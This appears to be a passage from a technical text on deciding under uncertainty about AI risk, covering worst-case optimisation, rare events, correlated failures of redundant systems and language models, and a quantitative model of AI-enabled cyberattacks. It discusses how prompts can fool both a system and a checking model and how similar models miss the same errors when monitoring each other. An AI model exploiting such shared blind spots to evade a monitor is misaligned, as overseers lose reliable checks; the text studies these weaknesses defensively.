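Each of these sets builds in an assumption about the tail. An analyst with good evidence about the tail would want a Rényi set, which preserves that evidence and thickens the tail by a known factor. But with only 20 large losses to fit, the exponent is nearly unknown, and doubling a bad estimate of γ doesn't help much. The Wasserstein result avoids this problem, but better evidence about the tail doesn't change it either. If the analyst learned that the exponent was 3 instead of 2, the worst-case chance of a loss above $1 trillion would still be 1 in 24 million. The choice of s sets the tail exponent of the worst case, so the analyst should justify it as a choice of exponent.

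### Is the worst case too cautious?

Critics have long called worst-case methods too cautious. Kuhn and colleagues make this criticism of robust optimisation themselves, and add that moment sets always include implausible distributions. The tail results confirm this criticism for KL sets around heavy-tailed models, where the method can recommend almost any precaution.

A common reply to the objection that the method is too pessimistic is that the analyst can shrink the set of distributions. As the radius falls to zero, the decision returns to the ordinary one, and tests by Gotoh and colleagues show that the first small steps away from it can reduce expected performance very little. This reply is a good one when there are enough data to choose a radius. Decisions that trust an estimate completely suffer from the optimiser's curse, so part of the method's apparent pessimism relative to them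 only corrects their optimistic bias.

In the deployment example, the method only replaces an estimate of 0.002 with one of 0.011, just as maxmin used the top of the range. It does more when the worst distribution differs from one decision to another, because no single pessimistic estimate would then lead to the same choice.

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, consider what to do when nobody can justify a radius for the set of distributions. They have in mind predictions from modern machine learning, which are often accurate, but whose only provable error limit may be so large that the worst-case guarantee is worthless. In one example, a planner places a hub to serve customers whose locations are uncertain, and the customers' frustration grows with the square of their distance from the hub. Even a small Wasserstein radius allows a few customers to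 be extremely far away, so the guaranteed limit on frustration grows without bound as the region gets larger.

They also find that minimax regret, despite doing well in the deployment example, can be less cautious than simply trusting the estimate. Suppose the company's estimate of p is 0.004, but p could be anywhere from 0 to 0.006. The estimate favours Safeguard, with an expected payoff of 6.6 against 6 for Release. The largest regret is 3 for Safeguard, at p = 0, and 2.4 for Release, at p = 0.006. Minimax regret therefore leads the company to drop the safeguard.

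Their alternative compares only worst cases. For a given size of ambiguity set, they define a decision's adversarial regret as its worst-case cost minus the lowest worst-case cost that any decision could have achieved with the same set. They look for a decision that keeps this regret small for every size of set. In this example, the highest possible p grows from 0.004 to 0.006 as the set expands. Safeguard has the lowest worst-case cost at every size, so its adversarial regret is always zero and the company chooses it.

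The company no longer has to choose a radius, but it still has to limit the largest set. With an estimate of 0.002, Withhold's adversarial regret is largest at the smallest set, where it is 8. Safeguard's stays below 8 as long as p can't exceed 0.15, so the company uses the safeguard. If p could be as high as 0.2, Safeguard's adversarial regret would reach 13, and the company would withhold. As with minimax regret, such a limit is easier to defend than a precise figure, which makes this approach promising for AI systems. In experiments, Kurtz and van Parys found that the approach gave a better trade-off between average and worst-case results than existing methods.

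### Computing with very rare events

Worst-case probabilities of rare events are also hard to compute, because ordinary simulation almost never produces such events. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) presents an efficient method for normally distributed risks. By duality, the worst-case probability of entering a danger zone equals the ordinary probability of entering a slightly larger zone. The method uses importance sampling first to find how much larger the zone must be and then to estimate the probability of entering it. Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to language models. Unusually, for a large fixed number of samples, the method's relative error shrinks as the event gets rarer.

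They also prove that the worst-case chance of exceeding a level r standard deviations above the mean falls no faster than about δ²/r² as r grows, where δ is the radius in standard deviations. Under the normal distribution, the chance falls faster than exponentially. If r is 6 and δ is 0.1, the ordinary chance is about 1 in a billion and the worst-case chance is about 1 in 740. The adversary produces this worst case by moving only the top 0.13% of outcomes past the threshold. Using the same radius to shift the whole distribution by a tenth of a standard deviation would less than double the ordinary chance. For rare events, then, a small distance between distributions is not reassuring unless there is a reason to rule out changes concentrated in the tail.

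Finding the best decision is harder than evaluating one. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) studies problems where the goal is to minimise an average loss plus a heavily weighted term for extreme risk. The usual tool is stochastic gradient descent, the method behind most AI training, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that seems to reduce the objective. The paper shows that this method can fail whatever the step size.

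Their simplest example is to find a level x that a standard normal variable Z exceeds with a very small probability β, by minimising

x + E[max(Z − x, 0)]/β

The minimum value is the conditional value-at-risk. With β at 1 in 100,000, the minimum is at x ≈ 4.3. The function's slope is about −50,000 at x = 0 but always between 0 and 1 above 4.3, so large steps from x = 0 go far past the minimum. In the experiment, one step size moved the search from 0 to 5.4 in a single step, after which it moved back too slowly to reach the minimum within 2,000 steps. A smaller step size was too slow from the start.

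The remedy is to start the search from a decision that is already very safe and relax it gradually. In the example, the search reliably reached the answer from every starting point above it, once the step size was well chosen. It also needed a technique such as importance sampling to generate enough extreme events. Without one, it needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to be equally stable. This advice applies to where a computer begins its search, not to how a company should release a product. Lam and Meesena also assume light tails, so their guarantees don't extend to the power-law losses that cause the most trouble elsewhere.

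### Stress-testing AI systems

In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) propose using distributionally robust optimisation to test AI agents that place orders, route vehicles or balance power grids. They argue that good average performance is weak evidence of safety in these tasks, because rare conditions can account for most of the harm. One of their examples is a Waymo recall, disclosed in December 2025, over software that could let its cars pass stopped school buses.

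Their protocol has six steps. The designers

1. write down the constraints that the system must never violate and the loss they want to limit;
2. identify the ways in which conditions could plausibly change;
3. choose a type of ambiguity set;
4. set its size using past periods of stress;
5. decide how much performance to give up for robustness;
6. set triggers that restrict the system, or hand control to a person, when results in operation fall outside the robust bound.

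They also want designers to report the ordinary and worst-case results side by side, so that managers and regulators can see how much caution lowers the ordinary result. The company would report 8 and −1.1 for Release, and 6.8 and 5.9 for Safeguard. To find the worst conditions, they suggest training a generative model to search for the scenarios that do the most damage to the particular system being tested, instead of relying on a list written by people.

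The paper proposes a protocol but doesn't test it on a working system. The protocol's second and fourth steps are the weakest for AI, because a search can explore only the kinds of change that its designers allowed for, and a new type of agent has few past periods of stress from which to set a radius. The proposal looks most convincing for power grids and supply chains, perhaps because they have decades of such periods to draw on.

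The sixth step is valuable because it doesn't depend on the set being right, but triggers are slow when events are rare. Suppose the company runs 200 copies of its system behind the safeguard for a year and logs every event, including those the safeguard stops. It expects 0.4 events if p is 0.002 and 2.2 if p is at the robust bound of 0.011. A trigger at three events would give a false alarm in 0.8% of years but miss a p of 0.011 in 62% of them. A trigger at two would give a false alarm in 6% of years and miss a p of 0.011 in 35%. All four percentages assume that the copies fail independently, which is doubtful if they share a model.

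## The assumption that events and failures are independent

The false-alarm and miss rates for the company's trigger assumed that 200 copies of its system fail independently. The probabilities of independent events multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

The company's calculations assume independence in three places. The rule of three assumes that observations are independent, because it multiplies the chances of a year without an event across separate years. The Poisson model assumes that events occur independently over time. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards assumes that they fail independently. All three assumptions are doubtful because copies of an AI system usually share a model and a supplier and face the same attackers.

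### Thirty copies in the same year

Suppose the company got its 30 clean system-years by running 30 copies for one year. All the copies faced that year's attackers, software updates and users. If the year happened to be quiet, it was quiet for every copy, so the record reveals less about the long-run average of p than 30 separate years would. (A flaw that is always in the model doesn't cause this problem, because it is simply part of p.)

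Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of any two copies, where 0 means independence and 1 means that all copies always have the same outcome. The average of n copies is then as variable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Statisticians call the divisor the design effect. With r = 0.1 it is 3.9, so 30 system-years count as about 7.7. Putting 7.7 in place of 30 in the equation behind the rule of three raises the upper bound on p from 0.095 to about 0.32.

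Under minimax regret, the company uses the safeguard if the upper bound is 0.095. If the bound is 0.32, the largest regret is about 25 for Safeguard and 10 for Withhold, so the company withholds. The choice switches at a correlation of only 0.03.

The design effect is exact for the variance of an average, but it is a rough guide when the record contains no events. In a fuller model, the beta-binomial, the copies are independent within a year and the probability of harm varies from year to year. With r = 0.1, the upper bound is about 0.21, so the company still withholds. In this model, 1,000 copies with no events in one year would lower the bound to about 0.07, compared with 0.003 under independence.

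Spreading the same exposure over more years helps more than adding copies. Five copies running for six years would count as about 21 independent system-years. The bound would then be 0.13 and Safeguard would again be the choice, but few AI models stay in service that long.

The company can't estimate r from a record without events, because every copy had the same outcome, but it could look at older products. In the earlier example of ten model versions, where one faulty version caused all six harmful events, the correlation between copies of the same version was about 0.16, so 0.1 isn't an unreasonably high guess.

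### Events that set off other events

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. Statisticians call a count overdispersed if its variance is larger. The monthly number of data breach reports in Japan from April to September 2026, before the surge in October, had a variance at least 13 times its mean. This can happen because the rate is rising, because a single attack hits many companies, or because some events cause others. The ratio alone doesn't show which of these happened.

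In a lecture on dependent failures, Zio (2025) distinguishes common-cause failures from cascading ones. Common-cause failures have a shared cause, as in the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. In a cascade, each failure puts more load on the components still working, as in the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. An AI system could suffer either kind. A faulty update might make every copy fail, or one successful attack might be publicised and imitated.

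A self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, describes the second case. The rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the rate of spontaneous events, the sum runs over all past events, and g measures how much an event raises the rate afterwards. Let η be the average number of further events that each event directly causes. Those events cause others in turn, so each spontaneous event leads to a cluster with an average size of

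1 + η + η² + … = 1 / (1 − η)

If η is 0.8, the average cluster has five events. If η is 1 or more, the average size is infinite.

The table compares two fleets of 200 copies, both with an average of two harmful events a year. It assumes that each cluster ends within the year.

| | Independent events | Self-exciting, η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of events | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 2 | 50 |
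| Chance of no events | 14% | 67% |
| Chance of ten or more | 1 in 21,500 | 1 in 19 |

If every event costs the same, the average loss is the same in both columns. An operator that only wants to maximise its expected payoff can then ignore the clustering, provided it already knows the frequency. The clustering still matters to an operator that would go bankrupt if ten events happened, and to an insurer whose policyholders all claim at once.

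Clustering also makes the frequency harder to estimate, because a year without events is likely even when the average is two events a year. The rule of three bounds only the number of spontaneous events, so with η = 0.8 the upper bound on the frequency of all events rises fivefold, from 0.015 to 0.075 per system-year.

Dependence between events also makes the company's trigger less reliable. Restricting the system after three logged events would miss a p of 0.011 in 83% of years, up from 62%, and would give a false alarm in 3%, up from 0.8%. A better rule might consider the causes of the events as well as their number, since three events with one cause are weaker evidence of a high average rate than three with different causes.

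### A safeguard that fails with the system

If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and are independent, they fail together 0.01% of the time. But the two separate figures are compatible with joint failure anywhere from never to 1% of the time. For failure rates a and b, the general limits are

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

Engineers often choose a value between these limits with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a common cause that disables every component at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. Two components with a failure rate of q then fail together with a probability of about

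βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1% and β at 10%, this is 0.11%, which is 11 times what it would be if failures were independent. Nearly all of the 0.11% comes from the common cause.

The same idea applies to the deployment example, where the safeguard has to catch failures of the system. Suppose 20% of harmful events have a cause that also defeats the safeguard. For example, the safeguard might be a second language model that checks the first one's answers, and some prompts might fool both. The safeguard misses all of these events and one in ten of the others, so its failure rate rises from 0.10 to

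0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

Safeguard's expected payoff is now 7 − 280p. It beats Withhold only when p is below 0.025, down from 0.07, and it beats Release only when p is above about 0.0042, up from 0.0033. Safeguard is therefore best over a narrower range, whose upper limit is 6 times the lower one instead of 21 times. At p = 0.05, its expected payoff falls from 2 to −7.

Making the safeguard better at stopping ordinary events would not help much. If it stopped 99 in 100 of them instead of 90, its overall failure rate would still be 0.21. Halving the common-cause share would reduce the rate to 0.19.

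Whether the company needs this correction depends on how it got the figure of 0.10. If it measured the figure on a representative sample of real harmful events, the figure already includes the effect of the common cause. If it measured the figure on planted failures of the kind the safeguard's designers had in mind, the figure probably omits that effect.

The beta-factor model is crude when there are more than two components, because it assumes that a common cause disables all of them or none. *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, describes a widely used alternative, the alpha-factor model, which estimates from past failures how often one component fails alone, how often exactly two fail together, and so on. Nuclear engineers have a shared database of common-cause failures for this purpose, but AI developers have no equivalent, so their choice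 of β is largely a guess.

A guess about how likely components are to fail together can also be too high. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has warned that uncertainties in its models could in some cases exaggerate the potential for common-cause failure and affect decisions. It can be difficult to decide which components belong in the same group. The same question could arise for two AI products from one supplier, since they may use different models.

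### Deciding with bounds

Knowing the limits on how often two layers fail together can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the company could add a second protective layer, which also costs 3 and stops nine in ten harmful events. If s is the share of harmful events that gets past both layers, the expected payoff is 4 − 1000ps. If the layers fail independently, s is 0.01, but without that assumption it could be anything from 0 to 0.1.

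At p = 0.05, the expected payoff is 2 with one layer. With two layers, it is 3.5 if they are independent and −1 if they always miss the same events. The second layer is worth buying if s, the probability that both layers miss an event, is below 0.04, which means the second layer catches more than 60% of what the first one misses. The company needs good evidence about whether the second layer meets that threshold, but not an exact figure for the dependence.

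Bounds for a whole fleet can be much wider. If each of 200 copies has a 1% chance of a harmful event, the chance of at least one event is 87% under independence. Without that assumption, it could be as low as 1%, if the copies always fail together, or as high as 100%. The expected number of events is two in every case.

When losses vary in size, the average total loss is the sum of the average individual losses, whether or not the losses are independent. The average of the worst 5% of totals is at most the sum of the averages for the worst 5% of each loss, and it equals that sum if the losses rise and fall together. A manager who can tolerate an average that high doesn't need to model the dependence between losses.

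### Copulas and dependence in the tail

A manager who can't afford the limit has to say how the losses vary together. A copula is a function C that joins two separate distributions, F and G, into a joint one:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

A copula lets an analyst choose the dependence between losses separately from the probability distribution of each loss. The Gaussian copula gives the ranks of the losses the same dependence as the ranks of correlated normal variables. Analysts find it convenient because two losses require only one number, the correlation between the two normal variables.

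The Gaussian copula is convenient, but it assumes that the worst losses are nearly independent. Tail dependence is the chance that Y exceeds a high level when X exceeds an equally rare one, in the limit as the levels become more extreme. Under the Gaussian copula, it is zero for any correlation below 1. The table uses a correlation of 0.5.

| Both levels | Chance that Y exceeds its level if X does, independent | The same chance, Gaussian copula |
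|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.4% |

Under a Student t copula with the same correlation and three degrees of freedom, the chance that Y exceeds its level when X does instead falls towards 31% and no lower, however extreme the level. Among a thousand pairs of losses, only about ten have X above its 1-in-100 level, so ordinary data do little to show which copula is right. Someone who worries about a fault in a shared model has a reason to prefer a copula with tail dependence, since such a fault could cause a very large loss in every product that uses the model.

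### Twenty-seven programs

The best evidence against assuming that separate designs fail independently comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If three versions each failed independently once in 1,000 runs, two or more would fail together in about three runs per million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the classic test of this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson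 then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on only 702 inputs in a million. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

The programmers had not copied from each other, but they shared some mistakes, including subtle ones. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but a computer's limited precision sometimes produces a different answer in close cases. Other programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

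Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given a mathematical explanation. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the key idea as variation in difficulty, meaning that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Even if two versions come from programmers who never met, the chance that both fail on a random input is

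E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The second is positive whenever difficulty varies between inputs. For example, if half of all versions fail on 1 input in 200 and none fail on the other inputs, each version fails 0.25% of the time. Two versions fail together 0.125% of the time, which is 200 times the probability under independence.

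If each version fails on an input with probability θ, a majority vote of three versions fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is lower than θ only if θ is below one half. Voting makes failure more likely on inputs where most versions fail.

Critics, mainly Algirdas Avizienis and some of his former students, said that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown this in a controlled comparison. They also pointed to a NASA experiment in which researchers used a process close to the one the critics recommended and still rejected independence. They said they had concluded only that the assumption failed for the programs in their own experiment, so predictions based on it could be too optimistic.

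### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

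Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who chooses two leading models from rival suppliers may therefore get less protection than they would expect from using different suppliers.

These percentages show which wrong answer the models choose when both fail, not how often both fail. Random choice is also a low baseline for agreement, because a question may have one wrong answer that would tempt anyone. Agreement on such an answer is still a problem for a vote among models, but it doesn't show that their training has a common flaw.

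Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the difference may be due to applicants who were unsuitable for the job rather than to error.

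Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ask what shared errors do to safeguards in which one model checks another. Their measure of similarity has the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement allows for the accuracy of both models. The simplest version counts only whether each answer is right or wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right, or both be wrong, on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, κ is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%, so the second model gets wrong 55% of the questions that the first does. The full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

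Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the study adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. If that continues, using one model to check another will be least reliable for the strongest models, where people may depend on it most.

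More recently, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested voting among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, they gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model scored 0.905, and a vote of all 15 scored 0.843. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help.

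That conclusion is too strong. The vote scored higher than 11 of the 15 models and well above their average of 0.746, so it would help someone who didn't know which model was best. A vote can also lose to the best model because it counts weak models equally. The vote's score is better evidence of shared errors when compared with the score expected from independent models, since a majority of 15 independent models with these scores would have been correct about 98% of the time. Some of the shortfall comes from the test, because a few of the hardest questions referred to documents that the models hadn't been given, and one contained a mistake.

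Li, Sarna and Lin, all from the reinsurer Munich Re or its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, also studied simpler systems in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025). They found that errors are correlated when models share training data, input features or an underlying foundation model. They used small samples and didn't try to make the models accurate, so the correlations may differ in size in commercial products.

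### How much diversity still helps

Correlated failures reduce the benefit of adding a second version, but usually don't eliminate it. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single version failed on an average of 702 inputs in a million, and a vote among three versions failed on an average of 37, which is 19 times fewer. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, more than 600 times fewer than a single version.

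*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the entry test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting in groups of three versions still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents.

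The average overstates how much voting improved on most versions. One version failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-version average. Without it, that average would be 173 failures, and voting would reduce it only to about 136. Voting protected well against that one bad program but did much less about a misunderstanding that many versions shared. The published figures fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. Many of them had calculated the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing those points. Changing the language or the company behind the agent did not reliably prevent that mistake.

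Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, collects results from other experiments with human programmers.

| Experiment | Reduction in failures from a vote of three |
|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 19 times |
| NASA, 20 versions | 4 times |
| Flight controller, 12 versions | 13 times |
| Ron and colleagues, 48 versions by AI agents | 3 times |

The NASA figure is uncertain because the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a roughly 30-fold reduction for the same experiment. The reduction for the flight controller was 58-fold when Bishop included the voting system's ability to correct errors. The flight controller project had better programs with fewer shared faults.

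Bishop also explains why the missile program may be close to a worst case. Many of its steps give a true result if any one of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition then shows only when all the others are false, which happens on the same inputs in every version, so unrelated mistakes can appear together in the output. In another experiment, Bishop found pairs of faults that never caused a failure at the same time, because one could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0.

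*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain expected from voting among independently failing programs remains when language models write the code. The study used 12 models, 224 programming problems and five languages. The share of solutions that passed every test rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for votes among five, which was 44% of the gain expected under independence. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that gain. Asking a model to be unconventional made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed, where a backup matters most.

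The calculation of the possible gain treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so part of the missing 56% reflects difficult tests rather than similar models. A buyer loses the protection either way, but choosing different models can't recover the part lost to tests that every model finds difficult.

The differences between models that are easiest to see may also be the wrong ones for judging whether their failures are independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models in pairs. The study measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, after removing the effect of character frequency. The combined text compresses better if the answers share patterns. The study then checked how often the two models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, beyond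 what chance and tempting options would explain.

The pairs that differed most by this measure had 48% less excess agreement than the pairs that differed least. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning had almost the same excess agreement as pairs whose answers were most alike. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether choosing models this way improves a vote or a safeguard. But the method needs only the models' outputs, so a buyer could try it on commercial systems.

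### When independence is close enough

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that engineers generally accept independence for hardware that fails through physical wear. Two pumps of different ages wear out at different times, for reasons mostly specific to each pump. This reasoning doesn't apply to a design fault, because every copy has it from the first day.

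Safeguards that work in different ways fail more independently than two versions of the same safeguard. Bishop's examples from nuclear power are concrete containment, shutdown rods and water containing boron. An AI agent that handles payments might have a second model that reviews its decisions and a spending limit enforced by the bank. A prompt that fools both models won't raise the limit, although someone with access to both the review model and the bank's system could still defeat both safeguards.

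Some calculations also tolerate more dependence than others. For the 30 clean copies, a correlation below 0.03 leaves the minimax-regret choice unchanged. The joint failure rate of good safeguards is far more sensitive to dependence. A common-cause share of 1% raises the joint failure rate of two safeguards only from 9% to 9.1% if each fails 30% of the time, but doubles it if each fails 1% of the time. Better safeguards therefore need stronger evidence of independence, which is harder to collect because failures are rarer.

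Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability such software needs. Even for two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, confirming that they fail together no more than once in 10,000 trials would take about 30,000 trials without a joint failure. Testing each safeguard separately, however long, would not show how often they fail together.

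The company's requirement for its second layer is much easier to check. Suppose the company plants 1,000 failures and 20 get past both layers. That is twice as many as independence predicts, but the 95% upper bound on s is about 0.029, below the 0.04 at which the layer stops being worth its price. The planted failures have to resemble real ones and differ from each other, because a thousand rewordings of 20 attacks could provide little more evidence than 20 tests.

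## How AI developers and regulators estimate and limit risk

Planted failures can show how often two safeguards miss the same attack. Estimating the total expected harm also requires knowing how many people will attack, how often they will try and how much damage a successful attack will do. Planted failures can't provide these figures, and hardly any of them are on record for AI. SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, has tried to estimate them.

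### Ransomware against small firms

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe SaferAI's method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine scenarios, which range from an amateur sending fake invoices to a state stealing secrets. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack, and each uses the same formula:

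yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small firms, copy their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The analysts first estimate a baseline, meaning the harm if AI gave the criminals no real help. They assume ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year. An attempt must get through nine steps that can fail. For example, the attackers have a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running their own code, 70% of gaining administrator rights and 65% of spreading to other machines. The nine probabilities multiply to 6.4%. A success costs the victim about $815,000, of which $650,000 is for recovery. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, since only about 30% of victims pay. The baseline is therefore

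10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The analysts set the nine probabilities largely by their own judgement, because data on how often each step succeeds are rare. The costs come mainly from security firms, whose figures for the average ransom payment across companies of all sizes range from about $550,000 to $3.9 million, though not all for the same year. Murray and colleagues made one comparison with real totals. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they think work in such groups earned as much per person as these 100, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024. The two totals are reassuringly close, but the comparison covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage in the model.

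The analysts next estimate how AI changes the risk. They cannot observe criminals working with and without a given model, so they use two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), one with 40 hacking puzzles and one with 40 real software flaws. The analysts show experts a task from a benchmark and ask how likely attackers would be to get in if that were the hardest task the AI could do. They ask the same about the other uncertain factors, using five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

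Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round for a single scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the analysts had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. It draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this 100,000 times. The table shows the results for the ransomware scenario with the simulated experts.

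| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the range is about 200 times the bottom in the first row and about 100 times in the second.

The $103 million and the baseline of $102 million were calculated differently, so their similarity doesn't mean that AI made no difference. The baseline multiplies the most likely values, while the simulation uses a range for each step. Most of these ranges stretch much further below the most likely value than above it, so simulated attacks succeed less often than the baseline method suggests. Multiplying the most likely values for the AI of late 2025 gives about $258 million, or 2.5 times the baseline. For AI that solves every task,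 it gives about $590 million, or 5.7 times the baseline. Models have improved so much since 2025 that the higher figure may now be the more relevant one.

The human experts expected larger increases in total harm than the experts simulated by the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying these estimates together compounds the gaps, so if three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low.

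The AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. It fell in those two partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The model also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline, which cuts off the high values and lowers the average even if nothing else changes. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of their exact figures for decisions yet.

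### What the model links and what it leaves out

The simulation runs on a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. The SaferAI model includes three kinds of dependence. Each step's probability is conditional on the attack having got through the previous step, so the nine probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent. The factors that AI affects all depend on benchmark scores, so a more capable model can raise several at once. In each run, the computer takes every value from the same expert, so a pessimist's high figures stay together and the range is wider than it would be if the computer mixed the experts.

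The model treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent, although Murray and colleagues accept that easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. Leaving out this link makes the estimate too low. For example, if 5 groups with a 2% chance of success per attempt and 15 groups with a 10% chance are equally likely, the averages are 10 groups and 6%. At 200 attempts per group and $815,000 per success, these averages give an expected harm of $98 million a year. The correct figure is $130 million, because the high values occur together.

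Other omissions could make the estimate too high or too low. In the model, attackers have full use of the AI, as if it had no safeguards, and defenders don't respond. No scenario affects another, even though one is about criminals who sell stolen passwords, which ransomware groups buy. Every factor has a maximum value, so the model can't produce a heavy tail. Both papers recommend modelling extreme losses separately. The range in the table describes uncertainty about the average yearly harm, so the harm in a particular year could fall outside it.

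Murray and colleagues tested their review process by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert, who objected to all three. This shows that the expert was paying attention and could spot a badly wrong figure, but not that the other nine probabilities were right. The test also involved only one expert.

Such a model may be most useful for showing people where they disagree. Someone who thinks $102 million is too low has to say which the model underestimates: the number of groups, attempts or successes, or the amount of damage. If the model predicts that harm will rise tenfold and the actual totals hardly change, the model needs correcting.

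### Six levels of treating uncertainty

In *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (1996), the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell distinguished six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. The table applies them to the deployment example.

| Level | What the analyst reports | In the deployment example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard exists | The system could cause a harmful event |
| 1 | The worst case | The event happens and costs 1000 |
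| 2 | A plausible upper bound | p is at most 0.095 |
| 3 | A best estimate | p is about 0.002 |
| 4 | One probability distribution for the loss | A 0.2% chance of losing 1000 |
| 5 | A distribution over such distributions | A 98% chance that p is 0 and a 2% chance that it is 0.1 |

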